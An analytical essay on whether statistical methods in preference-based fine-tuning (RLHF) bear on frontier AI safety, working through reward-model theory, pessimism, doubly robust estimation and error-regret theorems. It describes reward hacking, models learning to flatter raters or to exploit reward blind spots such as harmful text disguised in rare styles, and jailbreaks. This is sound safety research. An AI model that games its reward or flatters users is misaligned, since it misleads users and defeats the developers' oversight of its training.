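# Does statistical rigor in preference-based fine-tuning matter for the safety of frontier AI?

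## The question and the terms it needs

In preference-based fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model already trained to predict text and adjusts it to give answers people prefer. The evidence about what people prefer comes mostly from comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used RLHF on their chat models before release. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, now treats it as one of the methods used in post-training, the collective name for what developers do to a model after it has learned from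 bulk text.

Preference-based fine-tuning is relevant to safety because developers use it to teach models how to behave as well as how to do tasks. Harmlessness is hard to define with a single correct answer, but people can recognise it much more easily when they compare two answers.

Statisticians have analysed paired comparisons for more than seventy years, and many now propose holding preference-based fine-tuning to the standards they would expect of a clinical trial or an opinion poll, with confidence intervals, sample-size bounds and tests. These methods may not provide guarantees that matter for the safety of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The larger errors may lie in what the reward measures and in how strongly training optimises for it.

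### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the pipeline for readers trained in statistics. The developer first fine-tunes the pretrained model on answers that people wrote, so that it follows instructions and keeps to a format. Raters then compare answers. One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. An older model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only which answer the rater preferred, not why (the right name, the fuller sentence, the caveat) or by how much.

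To turn many such labels into a score, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper of 1952. Every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so the scores rank the answers to a prompt but have no natural zero. This has some bearing on safety, because two dangerous answers can differ in score just as two harmless ones can, and the comparison doesn't set a score below which an answer is unacceptable.

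Developers fit the reward model, written r̂, by maximum likelihood. Out of all the functions their network can represent, they look for the one under which the recorded choices were most probable. With n comparisons, in each of which an answer y_w won and an answer y_l lost, they maximise

(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, fitting it to pairwise preferences is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, which is why much statistical theory carries over. In practice, the developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

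The last step trains the language model itself. In this role its name is the policy, a rule π that assigns probabilities to answers for each prompt. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

average of r̂(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the model as it was before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the constant τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is included because r̂ is imperfect. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models in this kind of training often learn to produce nonsense.

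The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/τ). When τ is small, small differences in score cause large differences in behaviour. "Optimisation pressure" is how far training, or selection among sampled answers, pushes the policy towards high reward. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same solution to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so any flaws in that assumption affect it too.

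Two newer methods change where the reward comes from. Verifiable rewards replace the rater and the reward model with a program that checks the answer, such as a test suite for code. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model that supplies the preference labels or scores.

### Estimation error and specification error

Write u(x, y) for the true value of an answer, by whatever standard the developer really cares about. Nobody observes u. Training uses r̂, and Liu and colleagues put everything that separates the two into one error term, u = r̂ + ε. Reward hacking, in which a policy gains measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, happens where r̂ overstates u. (The survey places the danger where ε is large and positive. By its own equation ε is negative there.)

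A single ε is too coarse for the question at hand. Let r* be the reward that the same fitting procedure would reach with unlimited data of the same kind, meaning the same sort of raters, prompts and answers, the same instructions and the same form of model. Then

u − r̂ = (u − r*) + (r* − r̂)

The term r* − r̂ is estimation error. It exists because the developer has a finite number of noisy comparisons, and in well-behaved cases it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term u − r* is specification error, and n does not appear in it at all. (Comparisons fix scores only up to a constant, so both terms make sense only for differences between answers to the same prompt.)

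A confidence interval around r̂ is therefore an interval for r*. It is also an interval for u only to the extent that r* is close to u, and it provides no evidence of how close they are.

A hypothetical example illustrates the two errors. A chatbot asked to comment on people's plans can give a flattering answer or a plain one. Raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, though it serves them better only 45% of the time. A developer who collects n comparisons estimates the 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

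| Comparisons | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Gap between approval and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.15 |

The extra data slightly reduce the chance that the developer trains the model in the right direction, which happens only if the plain answer wins a majority by luck. That chance is just under 2% with 100 comparisons and practically nil with 10,000.

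Optimisation then enlarges the mistake. In Bradley–Terry terms, a 60% preference for flattery is a score difference of 0.41 in its favour, while the true value on the same scale is a difference of 0.20 against it. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time. The trained policy then flatters 60% of the time with τ = 1 and 98% of the time with τ = 0.1. A policy trained on the true value with τ = 0.1 would flatter 12% of the time. A more precise estimate of the preference in the labels would not have removed the bias towards flattery, and a stronger KL penalty would have limited its effect without correcting it.

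Statistics can still help, but only with another kind of data. Suppose the developer pays for an audit of 100 cases, in which a trusted check, independent of the training reward, determines which answer served the user better. The audited rate has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing it with the rate from the 10,000 ordinary comparisons reveals the gap of 0.15, which is three standard errors. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters could not reveal this gap.

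### A wrong model and wrong labels

Specification error can come from a wrong statistical model or from labels that measure the wrong thing. These two causes need different remedies, and statisticians may be able to help with at least one of them.

The first problem is a wrong model. The plain Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one score and treats all raters as interchangeable. If some raters choose carefully and others nearly at random, or if a weighted sum of features leaves out how two features interact, r* will be off even though the labels contain the information a better model would need. A statistician can often detect the error, because the fitted probabilities will not match the observed choices, and can correct it by fitting a richer model to the same data. Liu and colleagues review many such corrections. Some give each rater a reliability parameter. One, a "doubly robust"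 method, still converges on the right quantity if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy is correct.

Labels that measure the wrong thing are harder to deal with. In the flattery case, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly because there are only two answers and one probability to fit, so a test of fit would find nothing wrong. But raters record which answer they approve of, while the developer wants the answer that benefits the raters. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging two-dimensional renderings of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object. The raters could not see the difference on the screen, so no reanalysis of their labels could have revealed it.

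Comparisons can also throw away information that raters have. In another of their examples, actions of type A are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Actions of type B are plainly worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks their value and puts it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B is worth at least 4 on average if the zeros are correct. A model fitted to many such comparisons will learn, with great precision, to prefer the worse action. Asking raters for ratings instead of choices might recover some of the lost information, though according to the same survey, people calibrate numerical ratings poorly.

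### Why thin coverage lies between the two

Coverage is how well the training data represent the answers the optimised policy will produce. When coverage is poor, the resulting error can belong to either term of the decomposition, depending on how poor the coverage is.

Suppose that one comparison in 10,000 involves answers written in some unusual style. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons then holds about ten of them, and a 60% preference among ten comparisons has a standard error of 0.15. This uncertainty is estimation error, which more data of the same kind will remove. But the amount of data needed is impractical, since reducing the standard error for that style to 0.0049 would take about 100 million comparisons in all.

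Now suppose the reference model never writes in that style, so the data contains no examples of it, but the policy finds it during training. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not include it. The value of r* for that style depends on how the network extrapolates, and the error counts as specification error. Casper and colleagues describe this problem when they write that many reward functions can fit the feedback "even in the limit of infinite training data".

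Optimisation tends to move a policy from well-covered answers towards uncovered ones, because it searches for high values of r̂, and some of the highest lie where few comparisons have corrected r̂. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift between the distribution that trained the reward model and the distribution that the optimised policy induces, and they conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour after training. The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons periodically on the new policy's answers, which changes the kind of data and therefore r* itself. Timing also matters, because collecting too often wastes existing labels, while collecting too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. A more formal remedy from statistics is pessimism, which means optimising a lower confidence bound on the reward instead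 of the point estimate. The theorems for pessimism explicitly assume coverage.

### What the statisticians claim and what the critics claim

Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim for statistical inference. Comparisons arrive adaptively, prompts are uneven and raters differ, and they write that methods that remain valid under these conditions are still largely missing. They call developing such methods central to turning RLHF from a "heuristic alignment pipeline" into something open to statistical interpretation. This claim is only about interpretability, which is weaker than safety. But in their closing agenda they also ask how to certify safe deployment under uncertainty. They reason that most current methods optimise an average, while some applications need more than a good average.

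Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, makes a broader case for statistical foundations. He means inferential statistics, which uses interpretable parameters and states its uncertainty, rather than methods judged only by how well they predict. He gives two reasons. First, language models depend on data and generate their answers at random, so variability is inherent to them. Second, they are black boxes, and he expects them to remain so because architectures keep changing and each generation is replaced before anyone has understood it. He argues that statistical models of inputs and outputs may be the only practical way to study behaviour that nobody can derive from first principles. RLHF is one of his examples, and he points to open questions about sample efficiency and whether learned preferences generalise, and to studies that found current methods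 misrepresent the range of human preferences.

One could easily accept nearly all of this and still doubt that it matters much for safety. Su shows that statistics can contribute to work on language models, but he does not try to show that estimation error is what makes a model dangerous. His examples range from watermarking to faster text generation.

Casper and colleagues give reasons for doubt. They divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methodology within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which require something other than RLHF. They class careless raters and the shifting distribution of answers as tractable. Several of the fundamental problems are specification errors in the sense used here. Raters cannot judge hard tasks well. In a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries missed over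 half of the critical errors. Raters can also be misled, so training rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. Reward models learn to predict approval rather than benefit. A single reward function also has to represent many people, although raters in three well-known projects agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Apart from these problems with the reward, a policy can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it saw in training was correct.

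The two camps overlap more than this summary suggests. Liu and colleagues devote a section to reward hacking, and Casper and colleagues recommend tracking uncertainty in the learned reward. Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" for problems that can't be fully solved within RLHF, whatever their size. They add that the boundary is soft and that better methods can ease even these problems. The camps disagree about how much of u − r̂ in a real system is specification error, and neither survey measures it.

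There is reason to expect specification error to matter more, relative to estimation error, as models improve. Developers can reduce estimation error by paying for more comparisons, but raters' ability to judge answers does not grow in the same way, while the answers get longer and more technical. Casper and colleagues also cite experiments in a set of simulated environments by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022), in which more capable agents were more prone to reward hacking. This evidence is suggestive and comes from systems much weaker than today's, though the mechanism does not depend on that weakness.

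Statisticians can fairly reply that deciding what to estimate is also part of their discipline. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward should represent average utility, a subgroup's utility, each person's own utility or some robust aggregate, and which of these can be identified from comparisons. A developer who had to answer such questions before collecting labels might notice that "preferred by raters" and "good for users" are different targets. That benefit is real, but it comes from asking what to estimate and doesn't depend on computing a confidence interval.

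### Whether the work needs safety researchers

People who work on AI safety also disagree about whether they should work on reducing estimation error. One side holds that this problem needs their help least, because developers already have commercial reasons to fix it. Comparisons cost money, so developers would gladly fit the same reward model from half the labels. A noisy reward model makes a worse product, and customers notice. On this view, a method that doubles the data efficiency of RLHF only makes models more useful, and safety researchers should work on failures that developers have no commercial reason to fix, such as answers that look good but aren't.

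The other side answers that harder problems become easier to study once the basic method works, because researchers can then observe its failures instead of guessing at them. Several proposals for supervising stronger systems also involve training on expensive human judgements, often made with help from AI systems, so learning more from each judgement would help there too. Su writes that theory has lagged behind practice since the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012), and that the gap is widening. If statisticians wait for the field to settle, he argues, less careful methods may become standard and be hard to replace.

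The lag by itself proves little, because theory can trail practice when practice works well without it. The commercial argument is better, but limited. Market pressure pushes developers to fix errors that show up in the average conversation. It gives them much less reason to fix a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, which few customers will ever see, or to provide a guarantee whose main use is to let outsiders check their claims. So the case for leaving statistics to the developers is strong for sample efficiency but weak for rare harms, which ordinary product testing is least likely to find.

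### What a safety guarantee has to specify

A theorem or test is relevant to safety only if we can state what it bounds, for which inputs, and under which assumptions. Results about RLHF differ greatly on all three points, but people use the word "guarantee" for all of them.

A statistical bound's relevance to safety depends on what it bounds. A bound on the error of reward parameters concerns the reward model, not the policy's behaviour. A bound on regret, the shortfall in true value between the policy obtained and the best available one, is more relevant, provided that "true value" in the theorem means u. Very often it means the score that generated the labels, in which case the theorem assumes there is no specification error. A bound on the rate of harmful answers is the most relevant, but even a low rate can allow many harmful answers. If an auditor samples 3,000 answers and finds none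 harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful rate is about 0.1%. For a service that gives a million answers a day, that is compatible with a thousand harmful answers daily.

Most bounds hold on average over prompts from some fixed distribution, but attackers choose their prompts. Casper and colleagues say that RLHF seems to improve average performance but that its effect on worst-case behaviour is unclear. They cite the many jailbreaks, prompts built to get round a model's restrictions, that worked on models trained this way. A bound computed on the reference model's answers may also fail for the optimised policy, because that policy gives different answers.

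A useful test of an assumption is whether anyone could check it before release. An outsider can verify that a sample was random or that an audit was independent of the training reward. The data can partly show whether the Bradley–Terry model holds. No one can tell from the comparisons whether raters approve of what benefits them.

The developer in the flattery example could truthfully report, with 95% confidence, that raters prefer the flattering answer between 59% and 61% of the time. That statement is rigorous, but it only bounds how often raters prefer the answer. A more useful statement for judging safety would be that an independent audit found, with 95% confidence, that the released policy gives harmful answers to fewer than one in a thousand prompts drawn from a named source. Even that bound would not cover people who deliberately look for prompts outside the source.

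## Reward estimates with confidence bounds, and what they assume

Most theorems about RLHF assume no specification error, so that u equals r*, and bound the regret that results from having only n comparisons. A developer who cannot bound regret under this favourable assumption is unlikely to do so under realistic ones.

### A fitted reward can converge while the policy fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, present their results as a first step towards a theory of RLHF. They assume that the score is a weighted sum θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ holds the weights. In practice, φ would be the numbers that a pretrained language model computes just before its last layer. They also assume that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with some true weights θ*. The maximum-likelihood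 estimate θ̂ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The matrix Σ describes how the compared answers differed. It is the average, over all comparisons, of the difference between the two answers' features multiplied by its own transpose. The left side therefore measures the error in the weights, counting errors more in directions where the compared answers differed more. The estimate converges at the usual 1/√n rate by this measure, which excludes errors in directions where the compared answers never differed.

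A policy that maximises the fitted score may move in that direction. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simple example with one prompt and three possible answers. Answer A has a true score of 1, and B and C have true scores of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, C wins its only comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as C's score grows, so the fitted score has no upper limit. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer then always gives C, and its regret is 1, the full difference between the best and worst true scores.

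The table shows the scores relative to A when C has won by luck. The last column gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

| Answer | True score | Comparisons with A | Fitted score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1,000 | about −1 | about −1.1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | unlimited | about −3.7 |

More comparisons between A and B would not help, because the chance of the mistake is 27% whether there are a thousand or a million. That chance grows with the number of rare answers. If there were ten bad answers like C, each compared with A once, the chance that at least one beat A would be 96%.

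This is estimation error, since further comparisons between A and C would eventually correct it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* includes the standard theorem that the fitted scores converge to the true ones when the mix of comparisons stays fixed. It also includes a proof that for any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-answer problem in which the fitted model has at least a 9% chance of predicting new comparisons arbitrarily badly. The two results are compatible because the answer that causes the bad predictions can be different for each n. Because language has a long tail of rare answers, some kinds of answer will have appeared about once however many comparisons a developer buys.

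### Pessimism and its price

In the table, a pessimistic policy, which chooses by the lower bounds, picks A. It would switch to C only if C's lower bound rose above zero, which would take six wins in a row. An answer as bad as C has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of that.

For the general case, Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB² ) · ‖ (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) · average of (φ(x, π*(x)) − v) ‖

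| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| regret | The average true score of the best policy's answers minus that of the pessimistic policy's answers |
| d, n | The number of features and the number of comparisons |
| δ | The allowed probability that the bound fails |
| κ | 1 / (2 + e^M + e^(−M)), where M is the largest score difference the model allows |
| B, λ | The largest allowed length of θ, and a small positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible |
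| φ(x, π*(x)) − v | The features of the best policy's answer, measured from a fixed point v that the analyst chooses |
| C | A universal constant whose value the theorem leaves open |

The last factor, the coverage condition, is small when the comparisons varied a lot in the directions that lead to the best answers. If they didn't vary in those directions at all, it grows without limit as λ shrinks.

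The condition concerns only the best policy because, as long as the bounds hold, regret can't exceed the amount by which the lower bound undervalues that policy. That amount depends on the width of the confidence interval at the best policy's answers. The limit follows from two facts: the chosen policy's true value is at least as high as its lower bound, and its lower bound is at least as high as the best policy's, since the algorithm picks the policy with the highest lower bound. The data needn't cover every bad answer, because the pessimistic policy avoids answers that lack evidence in their favour. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when coverage is equally good.

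"Coverage" is a technical term here, and it is easy to read too much into it. In the paper's proof that the plain method fails, the best of the four answers appears in no comparison, but it counts as covered because its only feature is the one by which the two most-compared answers differ. This reasoning is valid if a feature is worth the same in every answer, as the weighted sum assumes. If a confident tone improves a correct answer but makes a dangerous one worse, comparisons of correct answers will make the dangerous one appear covered.

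The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features (a common width for a mid-sized language model), and the largest score difference is 2. With C and the coverage factor both set to 1 and λ set to 0, the bound on regret is about 1.9, only slightly below the maximum possible regret of 2. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 37 million comparisons. If the largest score difference were 5, it would take about 250 times as many. A difference of 5 means that raters prefer one answer 99.3% of the time, as one would hope when the other answer is dangerous. Actual regret is probably far below the bound, and the theorem is still a good reason to prefer one method over another, but a developer could not use it as evidence that a particular model is safe.

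The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but developers usually train every layer of a reward model, so the features change during training. For such rewards, Zhu and colleagues can prove only a bound with a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave a better one as an open problem. They also note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest substitutes, including the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, and regard their analysis as a theoretical rationale for that penalty.

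### Why staying close to the reference model is not enough

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that this substitute can fail. Their example has three answers with true scores between 0 and 1, and most of the data covers the best answer. With any dataset of two or more comparisons and any strength of penalty, direct preference optimisation has at least a 10% chance of producing a policy that scores more than 0.15 below the best one. The cause is again a single lucky label on a rare bad answer.

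The KL penalty does not prevent this because it only penalizes distance from the reference model, and a policy can stay near that model while moving dangerously far from the data. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each, but the developer took the comparisons from an older dataset in which C hardly appears. A policy can then shift a good deal of probability to C while staying fairly close to the reference model.

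The same paper covers the reverse mistake, in which a rare good answer loses its only comparison. Here the reference model is already the best policy available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. A model that correctly declines some unusual dangerous request could unlearn this because one rater happened to prefer an answer that complied. The usual theory of pessimism does not protect against this, because it guarantees only that the new policy will do about as well as the best policy the data cover, and here the data do not cover the good answer.

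Both results rely on comparisons of answers from other models. The paper acknowledges that an earlier guarantee for a related method holds when the answers come from the initial model, but notes that developers commonly reuse existing datasets. Its method combines a more cautious objective with labels that change during training, so that untrustworthy comparisons lose their influence. The method beat direct preference optimisation by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general answer quality. Improvements like these support the view that developers have commercial reasons to reduce estimation error, even without prompting from safety researchers.

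### Intervals when raters differ in reliability

The theorems so far treat all raters as interchangeable. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, drop this assumption by multiplying the score difference by a reliability s(z), which depends on known facts z about the rater, such as age:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s(z) · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) )

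When s is 1 for everyone, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with s near 0 chooses almost at random, and a rater with negative s tends to choose the worse answer.

Because s and r multiply each other, the data alone can't separate them. Doubling every reliability and halving every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The authors solve this by fixing part of s in advance as a known function of z. They then estimate the rest by alternating, improving the scores with the reliabilities held fixed and then the reliabilities with the scores held fixed. They prove that this procedure converges if it starts close enough to the truth, and that the resulting estimates are approximately normal in large samples. A 95% interval for an answer's score is then

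r̂(x, y) ± 1.96 · √( φ(x, y)ᵀ S φ(x, y) / n )

where S is an estimated covariance matrix that allows for the uncertainty in the reliabilities as well. The interval is wide for answers whose features the comparisons seldom varied.

In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals for the model's parameters contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time. But the intervals were long. With 600 comparisons their average length was 1.26, while the true values lay between 0.25 and 0.5, so a typical interval would have included zero. The simulated choices also came from the formula that the method assumes, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but can't show whether real raters follow the formula.

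Liu, Lu and Sun use the intervals in two ways. The simpler is to test whether one answer's true score is higher than another's, concluding that they differ only if the interval for the difference excludes zero. They compute this interval by adding the variances of the two scores, reasoning that different language models wrote the answers. But both scores come from the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated. The formula gives too wide an interval for two similar answers, making the test miss some real differences, and can give too narrow an interval for answers with opposite features.

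The confidence bounds can also be used in best-of-N selection, where a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The pessimistic version keeps the answer with the highest lower bound. If one answer scores 1.8 give or take 1.5, and another scores 1.4 give or take 0.3, the plain rule keeps the first and the pessimistic rule keeps the second. The expected regret of the pessimistic rule provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, again provided the comparisons cover the best answers well.

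This regret is measured against the best of the N candidates under the raters' shared score. If all N answers are harmful, the rule will select a harmful one, and its regret may be zero. The model also uses one reward for all raters, so if a group of them consistently wanted something different, the method would tend to classify them as unreliable.

### Doubly robust preference optimisation

Confidence intervals are valid only if the formula behind them is right. Doubly robust methods, which statisticians developed to handle missing data and estimate treatment effects, relax this requirement by combining two models, only one of which needs to be correct. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to RLHF in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*.

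The first quantity to estimate is the probability that an answer from a new policy beats an answer from the reference model. One way to estimate it from existing comparisons is to fit a preference model and use its predictions, which will be inaccurate if the preference model is wrong. Another is to reweight the raters' actual choices, giving each answer the weight π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so that answers count for more when the new policy is more likely to give them than the reference model is. This estimate will be inaccurate if the developer has misjudged how often the reference model gives each answer. The doubly robust estimate corrects the preference model's prediction by adding the reweighted difference between the raters' actual choices and the predicted ones.

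For example, suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, the new policy always gives B, and raters prefer B to A 30% of the time. The new policy beats the reference model with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32, counting identical answers as half a win. If a faulty preference model predicts that raters prefer B to A 60% of the time, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. In the data, 18% of the comparisons pair an A with a B, and B wins 30% of those instead of the predicted 60%, a difference of −0.3. B's weight is 1/0.1 = 10, and the formula halves the result because it uses every comparison in both orders. The correction is 0.18 × ½ × 10 × (−0.3) = −0.27, which brings the estimate back to 0.32.

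If the preference model had been right, the actual choices would have matched its predictions on average, and the correction would have been zero regardless of the weights. If both models are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a developer who thought the reference model gave B 20% of the time would use a weight of 5 and get 0.455.

Xu and colleagues train a policy to maximise this estimate, with a KL penalty. The usual two-step method, which fits a reward model and then optimises it, needs a correct preference model and a correct reward. Direct preference optimisation needs the Bradley–Terry assumption and a correct reference model. Xu and colleagues' method converges on the right policy if either the preference model or the reference model is correct. This helps developers who sample answers from their own model, because they know the answers' probabilities exactly and so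 automatically have a correct reference model. That condition is harder to meet with public datasets, which often mix answers from several models.

Thin coverage also makes this estimate unreliable. If the reference model gives an answer once in 10,000 times, that answer gets a weight of 10,000 under a policy that always gives it, and a single label can change the estimate substantially. Xu and colleagues cap the weights during training to avoid this. The cap stabilizes training but leaves the correction incomplete for rare answers, where the preference model is most likely to be wrong.

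Double robustness removes specification error that comes from a wrong statistical model, but not specification error that comes from the labels, because the estimator still targets how often raters would prefer the new policy's answers. In the flattery example, it would converge on 60% if either of its two models were correct.

### Calibration in real reward models

The intervals described so far assume that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers who want uncertainty estimates from large neural networks use approximations, and usually judge these by their calibration. When a well-calibrated model predicts a preference with 70% probability, raters agree with it about 70% of the time.

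*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four such approximations. Two are ensembles, which train several versions of the model's final part or of small add-on layers and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Another switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the result changes. The last is a Bayesian version of the weighted sum, similar to the intervals of Liu, Lu and Sun. The researchers trained the models on three preference datasets, the largest with about 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. The underlying language models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

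The Bayesian version did best in most settings but did worse than one of the ensembles on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the statistical method. Methods that keep the language model fixed improved considerably when it had already been trained as a reward model, and the researchers conclude that most earlier work could have benefited from starting with such a model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns on the researchers' combined score for accuracy and confidence, which they attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

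The calibration figures are less reassuring than they look. For the two model sizes that the researchers examined in detail, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was below 0.1, and the error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01. But the error of the bounds counts only cases in which the actual rate falls outside them, so a model could score a perfect 0 by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%. The combined score exists partly to penalise such vague bounds. A gap of 0.1 is also large if the aim is to rule out rare mistakes.

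The researchers measured calibration on a fixed set of answers. They deliberately left out the step in which a policy is optimised against the reward model, to study the uncertainty estimates separately. This makes the comparison cleaner, but pessimism works only if the bounds hold for the answers that optimisation finds. Good calibration on RewardBench is at best indirect evidence that they do.

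### Low test error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study whether a reward model that does well on its test data must produce a good policy. Their ICML paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, shows how indirect such evidence can be. Lukas Fluri summarizes the definitions and theorems on LessWrong.

Let D be the distribution of prompts and answers on which the developer trains and tests the reward model. The paper calls D safe, for an error tolerance ε and an allowed regret L, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with average error at most ε under D has regret below L. Error is measured as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and regret is scaled so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1. When D is not safe, a reward model can have a low test error and still lead to a policy with high regret, which the paper calls an error-regret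 mismatch.

They begin with a positive result. If D gives every prompt–answer pair some positive probability, then D is safe for a small enough ε. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D · L

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count and is 0 when there is only one step. R is the true reward, J is the average true reward that a policy collects, and min D is the probability of the rarest pair. A reward model can make a bad answer look like the best one only if it misjudges some answer by an amount comparable to L. If that answer has probability min D, the mistake adds only about L × min D to the average error, so the developer can rule it out only by getting the average error below that level. The bound is provably tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

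For a single prompt with one answer, γ is 0 and the two ranges are equal. If the rarest answer has probability 10⁻⁹ and the allowed regret is 0.1, the average error must be below 0.1 × 10⁻⁹/√2, or about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. If the error fell as 1/√n, starting from 1, this would take about 2 × 10²⁰ comparisons. A language model's rarest answer would be even less likely than 10⁻⁹. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word pieces from which a model builds text), one prompt has ten billion possible two-token answers, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰.

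The negative results apply when the developer fixes ε in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and its answers have a combined probability below ε under D, then D is unsafe. Fluri's example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise instructions for building a bomb. One could write the same instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are very rare in the training data, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its test error. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no answers in common, then no distribution is safe, because every distribution gives too little probability to the answers of at least one of them. If ε is 1%, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer are enough to make every distribution unsafe.

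Penalizing the trained model for moving away from the reference model does not remove the problem. A similar theorem holds for training with a general penalty, and another for RLHF with the Bradley–Terry model, a KL penalty and answers generated by the reference model itself. In the RLHF case, the data distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad answer is sufficiently unlikely under the reference model. This theorem does not require comparisons of other models' answers, which Rashidinejad and Tian needed for their counterexample.

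The exact solution from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose that true scores lie between 0 and 1, that the reference model nearly always gives answers worth 1, and that it gives one harmful answer, worth 0, with probability 10⁻⁹. Without a penalty, the policy would always give the harmful answer if the reward model scored it just above 1. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the reward model would have to score it at about 3.3 for the policy to give it 90% of the time. The penalty therefore requires a larger mistake, but that mistake still adds only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the average error over the reference model's answers.

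### How much a worst case should count

Fluri acknowledges the main weakness of these theorems, which is that they analyze the worst case. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution count as unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and he leaves open how far these failures explain the errors people observe in practice. He describes the results as "weak evidence" that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

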